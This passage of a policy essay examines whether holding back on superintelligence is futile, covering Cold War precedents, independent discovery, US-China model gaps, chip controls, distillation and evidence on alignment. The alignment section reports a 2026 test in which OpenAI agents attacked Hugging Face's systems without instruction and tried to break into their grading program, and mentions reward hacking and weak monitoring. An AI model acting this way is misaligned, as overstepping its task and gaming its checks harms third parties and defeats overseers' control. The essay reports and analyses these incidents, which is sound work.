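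The advocates were therefore right that the rival would build the bomb. But if York is right, they were wrong that falling behind for a while would have been disastrous, because the United States already had a sufficient deterrent and could have caught up. Falling behind on superintelligence would be similarly safe only if Aschenbrenner is wrong that a lead of months could be decisive.

York's point about the 1952 test also applies to AI, because a leader's progress can speed up its rivals. A commenter on Sharpe's essay suggested that if China is following by copying American models and smuggling American chips, an American pause would slow China too. Shulman replied that this was partly true but that he still expected the gap to close.

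### The missile gap and the Fifth Generation

In February 1960, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the "missile gap", although the United States was ahead throughout this period. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

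In 1960, American voters feared a Soviet arsenal that did not yet exist. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* describes how this mistaken fear still contributed to a destabilising build-up. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans did. Historians disagree about how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one.

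There has also been a false alarm about AI. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme to build computers that could reason. Some American researchers warned that Japan would take over the computer industry. Partly in response, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, spending about $1 billion on it over the next decade. Japan's project ended without achieving its main goals. By then DARPA had also stopped pursuing "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, according to the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* (2022).

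### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best precedent for the overtaking argument is biological weapons, which the United States gave up and the Soviet Union did not. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that prohibited developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme.

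Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a secret organisation that the Soviet leadership set up in 1973–74 and disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria, such as the one that causes plague, resistant to antibiotics, and the wider programme prepared anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the standard history, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas estimate that the programme employed roughly 60,000 people at its height.

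Other countries took a long time to find out that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some distinguished Western scientists found this plausible. Convincing evidence from inside the Soviet weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

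Moscow cheated on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, as anyone who distrusted it at the time would have predicted. But someone who cited the convention in 1985 as proof that great powers can give up a weapon had no good way of knowing that this was wrong. Harvard International Review still counts the ban among the great successes of the Cold War. The United States had sincerely renounced biological weapons first, but this did not lead the Soviet Union to do the same. The convention had no system of inspections, so Moscow gave up almost nothing by signing. In the 1990s Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's suspect sites, but the visits soon stopped, and in recent years the US State Department has reported that Russia still has an offensive programme.

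Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had taken this for granted. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff later reported that American double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret US programme. It is unclear how much difference this made, since the Soviet military and some ambitious biologists had their own reasons for wanting to develop the weapons. But at least some of the people who broke the convention thought they were keeping up with an American programme that had in fact ended.

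The case gives much less support to the claim that whoever holds back will be dominated. The Soviet Union gained an enormous lead in biological weapons, but this did not enable it to impose its will in the Cold War. Nixon's advisers had considered biological weapons unreliable and thought nuclear weapons would deter biological attacks on the United States. When the United States learned of the Soviet lead, it did not restart its own offensive programme, because matching the Soviet one would have gained it nothing.

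Supporters of racing describe a scenario with no such fallback against a superintelligence. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, twenty years of undetected cheating would be far worse than it was with anthrax, and twenty months might be enough to gain that advantage. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need inspections from the start. But the people who died in Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens, killed when the cheating government lost control of its own weapon. The main reply to the overtaking argument predicts the same loss of control for a rival that builds a superintelligence it cannot align.

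### Cloning, edited babies and mirror life

Biologists have sometimes restricted their own research without a treaty. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. *Human-level AI is not inevitable* cites this as an example of successful restraint. The pause succeeded, but it was temporary. Participants in a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules within a year, the experiments resumed, and a large industry grew out of them.

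Restraint over human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, and dozens of countries banned cloning a person. Nobody has since produced credible evidence of a cloned child. The remaining technical obstacles may be modest, since Chinese researchers cloned two macaque monkeys in 2017. But they needed 21 surrogate mothers to get two live births, and few people would accept such odds for a child. Cloning also offers most parents little that other fertility treatments don't, and it gives a country no obvious advantage over its rivals, so the bans have had few determined opponents.

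Editing the genes of embryos is more tempting, because it might one day prevent disease or improve children's abilities. Katja Grace points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that countries have mostly refrained from genetically modifying humans without an explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive. An international summit of scientists declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it.

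Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By the end of 2025 nobody else was known to have done the same, although several American start-ups had said they wanted to develop the technology.

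The rule could survive being broken by one scientist with a small team because his experiment put only three children at risk. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to prevent every violation if the first system might escape control or give its owner lasting dominance.

Mirror life is a closer match. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Scientists may eventually be able to build bacteria entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread unchecked by natural predators. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, recommended that nobody make them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe.

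If researchers are right about mirror bacteria, a country would gain nothing by creating them first, because the bacteria would infect its own people as readily as anyone else's. That seems to be why researchers reached agreement quickly. They also had little to give up, because they thought the technology was at least a decade away, no company depended on it, and chemists can make useful mirror-image drugs without making whole organisms. The agreement is too recent to show whether it would hold once creating mirror bacteria became easy.

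### The selection problem

Researchers have tried to collect such cases systematically. Maas lists about 160 technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt. AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, has a similar project on "resisted technological temptations", with case studies of geoengineering and of medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. A long list disproves the claim that people always build whatever they can, but it does not show how often they hold back, because some biases in such a list make restraint look more common than it is and others make it look less common.

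Some of the technologies Maas lists were probably never very tempting, so forgoing them took little restraint. One is Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It is hard to think of a target that would have needed it. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive. Poor batteries are a more likely reason for the decline of early electric cars than the one Maas gives, which is the more masculine image of petrol engines.

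Other cases are missing. Governments and companies may have dropped dangerous projects without leaving a record, and an unbuilt technology usually gets only a brief mention in histories. Maas adds that people looking back on such a technology tend to assume it would never have worked, and so overlook real decisions to hold back.

Secret violations bias the list the other way, by making restraint look more common than it was. Anyone who compiled it in 1985 would have counted Soviet biological weapons as a case of successful restraint. Restraint can also end after the list is compiled, as it did in 2018 when the first gene-edited babies were born.

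To estimate how often restraint succeeds, researchers would need to list every technology that was feasible, valuable to its builder and widely thought dangerous, and count how many nobody built. Nobody has such a list. The nearest thing may be the record on nuclear weapons. By Maas's count, states began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, which is impressive for such a powerful weapon. But many of those states had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them or came under pressure from one, and nine countries have nuclear weapons anyway. Maas concludes only that this record should make us slightly more optimistic about restraint.

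### Simultaneous discovery

The history of invention seems to offer more general support for the overtaking argument. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray approached the patent office about the telephone within hours of each other. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases in a 1922 paper. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

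Ogburn and Thomas's examples include the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. In a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes in *Convergence*, Ogburn and Thomas ask whether the electric railway was not inevitable once the railway and the electric motor existed. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that the sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining.

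A list of simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are, just as a list of abandoned technologies cannot show how common abandonment is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews studies of whole fields instead and estimates that another team makes the discovery first in only about 2–3% of scientific projects. If an abandoned idea has that same chance of being discovered each year, it has a 54–67% chance of remaining undiscovered after 20 years.

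Important ideas attract more people, which raises the chance each year that someone finds them. If that chance is 10%, the probability that nobody finds the idea within 20 years falls to 12%. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter looked at about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, he found that someone else had independently described or attempted the invention, and in 72 (38%), he found more than one success or near-success. The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's count suggests that this claim is too strong, although he had to make many judgement calls about which efforts were independent.

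We should expect many attempts to build superintelligence, because everyone in the field already thinks it would be important. If one company gave up, others would very likely carry on. That makes the company replaceable, but we can infer little from this about when superintelligence will be built. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions nobody has properly identified, one of which is that enough capable people are working on the problem. If funders cut that number far enough, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

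One developer that stops alone barely changes when superintelligence is built, but an agreement that stops most developers could delay it a great deal. Suppose ten groups are working on a problem, and each independently has a 10% chance of solving it in any year. The chance that nobody solves it within five years is about 0.5%. If one group gives up, that chance rises only to 0.9%. If eight give up, it rises to 35%. Real AI developers learn from one another, so their chances are not independent, but the contrast would remain.

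Inventions have also come much later than they could have. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, gives the bicycle and the cotton gin as examples, and Maas notes that people had been weaving for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733. When politics separates researchers, their work diverges. After the Soviet Union opened up, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years, and Diaconis found that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022) concludes that policy can probably greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, although the major ones will tend to appear eventually.

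### How AI differs from the historical cases

The precedents differ from frontier AI in ways that make restraint easier in some respects and harder in others.

| Technology | Cost of building it | Profit before it is finished | How easily outsiders can see it | Who suffers if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | A large state programme | None | Tests are easy to detect, design work is not | Mainly the target, and anyone under the fallout |
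| Biological weapons | Moderate for a state | None | Poorly, because a factory can pass for a medical plant | Possibly anyone, including the builder's own citizens |
| Cloned or edited babies | A small laboratory and a clinic | Little so far | Poorly, until someone announces a birth | The child, the mother and any descendants |
| Mirror bacteria | Uncertain, probably years of specialist work | Little | Poorly | Everyone |
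| Frontier AI | Many billions of dollars | Very large | Large data centres are visible, the work inside them is not | Everyone, if people lose control of a superintelligence |

The cost of frontier AI makes it easier to restrain. He Jiankui needed only a laboratory and some willing couples to create gene-edited babies, whereas a secret AI project would need chips and electricity on a scale that inspectors could look for. But a prohibited training run would be harder to recognise than a hydrogen bomb test, because it could pass for permitted work, much as Soviet bioweapons research at Biopreparat's institutes passed for drug research.

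Profit looks like the biggest obstacle to restraint in AI. None of the cases of lasting restraint required companies to give up a product that already earned them billions. AI companies can sell each model they build on the way to superintelligence, whereas the hydrogen bomb was worthless until it worked. Maas finds that states and companies have tended to abandon technologies that took long, uncertain development with nothing to sell in the meantime, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. He judges that these conditions are weak or absent for AI.

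Mirror life is the most hopeful comparison, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would also harm its builder. But mirror-life researchers largely agree about the danger, while AI developers do not. The Soviet officials who ran Biopreparat knew that anthrax could kill their own citizens, but judged that they could contain it.

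## How close today's rivals are, and whether any has solved alignment

AI developers can test many of their rivals' models to see how capable they are, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos had to guess how far Germany's bomb project had got. There is much less evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and most of it comes from the developers and a few outside evaluators.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

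The three leading American companies are so close that the lead can change within weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into an Intelligence Index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October 2026. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

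Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, keeps a similar index. Every model that has led it since 2023 has been American. The index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, so analysts can convert differences in score into months. OpenAI's best model has ranged from about a month and a half ahead of the trend to almost six months behind it, and Google's from less than a month ahead to about seven months behind. Both companies were furthest behind in 2024.

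Such rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company may be further ahead with an unreleased model. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Google's time in first place counts against this, at least on benchmarks.

Anthropic and OpenAI also made the same discovery at almost the same time when both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science, in October 2026. The conjecture held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the size of the formula. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic wrote that one of its internal models had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. If either company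 had not existed, the hypothesis would probably still have been refuted that month. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

This is one striking case, and people tend to notice coincidences, which also weakens the older lists of simultaneous inventions. But developers also copy each other's successes quickly. Epoch AI describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows the others that something is possible, so they work hard to do it too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

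The premise that someone else will build it is therefore close to true for any one of these companies. If Anthropic stopped, the frontier would probably advance almost as fast. But all three have American parent companies, so the US government could restrain them together. For the United States as a whole, the premise holds only if China can take its place.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

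The most carefully documented comparison comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about eight months behind. The method comes from educational testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves it with probability

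1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

CAISI estimated these quantities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the American and Chinese trends over time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It was far behind GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test. The scores imply that DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time.

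DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI does not publish, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern. Ihle suspects that Chinese laboratories are teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to.

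CAISI also thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis found a fairly constant gap, and that CAISI, as a US government agency, probably has a political agenda. That worry is reasonable, though CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To the US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap had shrunk during 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that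 models can complete half the time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap between public releases, because American companies often hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the US frontier since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
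| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, spring 2026 | 8 |
| Hindustan Times, on Tveit Ihle's analysis | Chinese and American models, before June 2026 | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| NDTV, on the UK institute's study | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, 2026 | 4–7, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Open-weight and closed models, September 2026 | 4.4 |
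| ChinaTalk | Chinese and American models, including unreleased ones | 8–9 |

Some people measure the gap in points or percentages, which can give a very different impression. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at only 2.7%. A small difference in score can still represent many months of work.

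Scores also change when the tests change. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, against 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. American models had improved a great deal in between, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the wider gap is real.

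This makes it risky to extrapolate. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models could handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends had continued from September, open models would have overtaken closed ones in about 11 months. Two months later, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap between them might grow to nine months.

These figures also measure the lead backwards, by how long ago the Americans were where the Chinese are now. The overtaking argument depends on how long China would need to reach the present American level. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that growth rates affect the answer, as does whether one compares individual models or fits a smooth trend. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and has been improving by two points a month. A follower improving by one point a month would need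 14 months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader's progress has recently sped up, as Amodei says it has, the backward-looking figure will understate the time needed to catch up.

### Chips and rented computing

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one. The best AI chips require manufacturing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China. China also cannot produce enough of the fast memory these chips need. Its abundant electricity, which Aschenbrenner cited as an advantage, cannot make up for these shortages. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips but does not supply the advanced ones China lacks.

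80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including, in 2026, more than a million Nvidia graphics cards designed mainly for games. They get others from smugglers, one group of whom replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Renting is their largest source of this computing power. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia to train a model on rented Nvidia servers, carrying the training data on hard drives in their suitcases.

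On 19 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict the renting of computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip controls. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power, roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

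Moonshot seems likely to suffer most. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with the company's operations, who said Moonshot expected the gap between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The same person thought K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. Zhipu had already fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5.

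These reports come from unnamed people and concern a rule only weeks old, and the Commerce Department may grant some licences. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers, some of whom are adapting their methods to Huawei's chips. He expects 2027 to show whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

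### Distillation

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one AI model to produce outputs that a developer then uses to train another. Distillation spares the follower much of the leader's trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports, for example, that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

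Chinese developers appear to distill American models on a very large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, most of them by Alibaba. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it attributes to changes in the model's architecture. Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, because it sells competing products and has urged American policymakers to tighten controls on both chips and distillation.

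Chinese researchers have made important advances of their own. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described a DeepSeek technique that reduced the computing and memory large models need, which other Chinese laboratories then adopted. Moonshot developed a technique for handling very long texts efficiently. So copying accounts for only part of Chinese progress.

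The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures ChinaTalk uses, estimated that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself put American companies about 13 months ahead, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit of following is larger. Even without stealing secrets, a follower can also buy older training data cheaply and learn which techniques worked.

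### Whether a slower leader slows its followers

The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese AI to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. The skier may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does. If the comparison is right, then contrary to the overtaking argument, China would also slow down if the United States did, because much of its speed comes from the United States.

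Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, if 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation is then worth about two doublings, the same as giving Chinese developers four times as many chips. The table applies the same rate to American companies that agree to use less computing power.

| Share of computing that American companies give up | Remaining advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
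|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None |

The last column is probably too pessimistic about the lead, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. The calculation also assumes that the past relation between computing and capability will hold when AI systems do much of the research. Still, it shows why American companies could give up half their computing without losing first place. Halving Chinese computing power, which stricter enforcement might conceivably do, would offset that loss.

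ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if American companies kept developing models at full speed but delayed releasing them for safety testing. Chinese developers can distil only models they have access to. If following American models saves them six months, and the Americans hold each model back for another six, the delay might set them back about as much as it does the Americans' customers, and the underlying gap could even grow. But capabilities inside American companies would keep growing just as fast, so the delay would do little to reduce the danger of losing control there.

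If the leading companies stopped completely rather than slowed down, Chinese companies would catch up and then have to advance by themselves, with fewer chips and nobody to copy. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, so Chinese companies' dependence on the leaders would delay them but not remove them as rivals.

Anthropic says its new defences against distillation have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress will also depend less on what American companies do, so a later American slowdown would have less effect on China.

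Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In July 2026 he told staff that the company would not distil other developers' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, he explained that copying could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance surpass the frontier. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind in the meantime. If other Chinese companies follow him, the water-skier comparison will become less accurate.

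### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

Some Chinese companies say they aim to build AGI or superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek aims to build AGI. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long", though he was talking about catching up with existing American models.

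The Chinese government's aims are less clear. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment, cited by Just Security, concluded that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. But China could gain that influence by selling cheap, useful AI worldwide. The "AI Plus" plan that its State Council published in August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, but none for building superintelligence. American intelligence agencies also have an uneven record of assessing rivals' programmes, as the missile gap showed.

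The Chinese government's behaviour over chips is better evidence than its plans. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. A government that believed a few months could decide who dominated the world would probably have let its companies buy the chips. But China might be preparing for a much longer race, in which dependence on an American supplier would be a weakness, or it might have a secret programme.

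American companies also inspired much of China's interest in AGI. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source familiar with the situation who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been looking for an important problem and considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, the spiral that led from Google to OpenAI and Anthropic also reached China.

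American terminology has made the evidence harder to interpret. BIS described its November rule as a measure on "super intelligence technology", and VOA calls Zhipu and Moonshot "superintelligence" developers, explaining that the term commonly means AI. Neither phrase is evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence in the stricter sense.

Several Chinese companies would probably build superintelligence if they could. But there is little public evidence that the Chinese state has made this a national goal on the scale Aschenbrenner feared, or that it would insist on going ahead if it also came to fear losing control.

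### What developers and evaluators say about alignment

The strength of the main reply to the overtaking argument depends on how close anyone is to solving alignment. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that alignment was not sufficiently solved. The same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing fast enough to outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Both men are leaders of companies that are among the most likely to build superintelligence, and they have commercial reasons to reassure people, which makes their warnings more credible. But they could also gain from rules that slowed their competitors, so their word alone is not enough to settle the question.

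Today's models nevertheless mostly do what users ask, or businesses would not pay for them. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's judgement that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of their training or the company's safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

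A safety case that relies on models being too weak to cause serious harm gets weaker as models become more capable. A good record on ordinary tasks is not an adequate substitute, because rare failures matter more as systems grow more powerful and are used more. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of behaving in a seriously harmful way on each task. Almost every user would find it reliable, but over a million independent tasks the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. Developers can repair the damage when a weak system fails, but they may not be able to when a superintelligence does.

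OpenAI had such a failure in July 2026. During a test, a large group of its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to do this, and the targets had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to break into the program grading them, and some sacrificed themselves so the group would succeed. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

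People still disagree about how much this was a failure of alignment and how much it was carelessness by OpenAI, and Alberto mentions both readings. Better security might have contained the agents, but poor security does not explain why they behaved that way once they had the chance. They seem to have pursued success on the test as a goal in itself and ignored what their developers would have wanted. Hendrycks's argument about selection predicts this kind of behaviour when training rewards results without checking how an agent got them.

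Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his essay, a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast. Although he runs OpenAI's main competitor, he writes that incidents like OpenAI's, but milder, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

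The incident is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading developers have nearly solved alignment, although the agents were not superintelligent and people could still stop them. If OpenAI could not keep present-day agents to their assigned task, we should not assume that it or a rival could do so with agents much cleverer than their supervisors.

Alignment might still improve quickly. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous agents was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these problems and test remedies. The systems that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis might also help with alignment research. But a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, and nobody has a comparable way to check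 whether a model has the goals its developers intended. A very capable but misaligned system could therefore propose an alignment method that people couldn't reliably assess.

### Alignment in China

There is much less public evidence about Chinese developers. The best-known government test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, measured how far Kimi K3 could get in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

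This shows weak protection against misuse, which is a different problem from misalignment, because a model that attacks a network at its user's request is following instructions. The American models would not make a fair comparison, because the testers had switched off some of their safeguards to measure the models' capabilities.

Zhipu has shown some concern for safety. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed publishing the model's weights because of the risk of cyberattacks, and that it studied the model's attempts at reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes to earn rewards without properly doing the task. Developers who publish their weights have a special reason to be careful, because they cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

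The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives the broadest comparison, though it grades companies' practices and doesn't measure whether their models are aligned. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored in the C range, while Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored in the D range. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for controlling systems at or beyond human level. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, but independent experts assign the grades.

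This gives limited support to Anthropic's bet that it matters which developer comes first. The leading American companies seem to take more precautions than the Chinese ones, and a follower that copies capabilities may understand them less well. But the difference between grades of C and D for present practices is weak evidence of who would succeed with a superintelligence, and the most serious known incident happened at an American company.

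Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Most measured American leads over China are shorter than a year. If China were an independent competitor, the United States could not delay for that long on its own without expecting China to catch up. China's dependence on American chips and models makes a delay more feasible, but a two-year delay would probably still require China to slow down too.

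## The 2026 proposals to slow down, and what surveys say

In 2026 the overtaking argument, previously made in essays and models, became part of everyday politics. Leaders of American AI companies asked for help in slowing down. The American president refused, citing China. The Chinese government accused one of those leaders of trying to hold China back.

### From the July letter to the September essay

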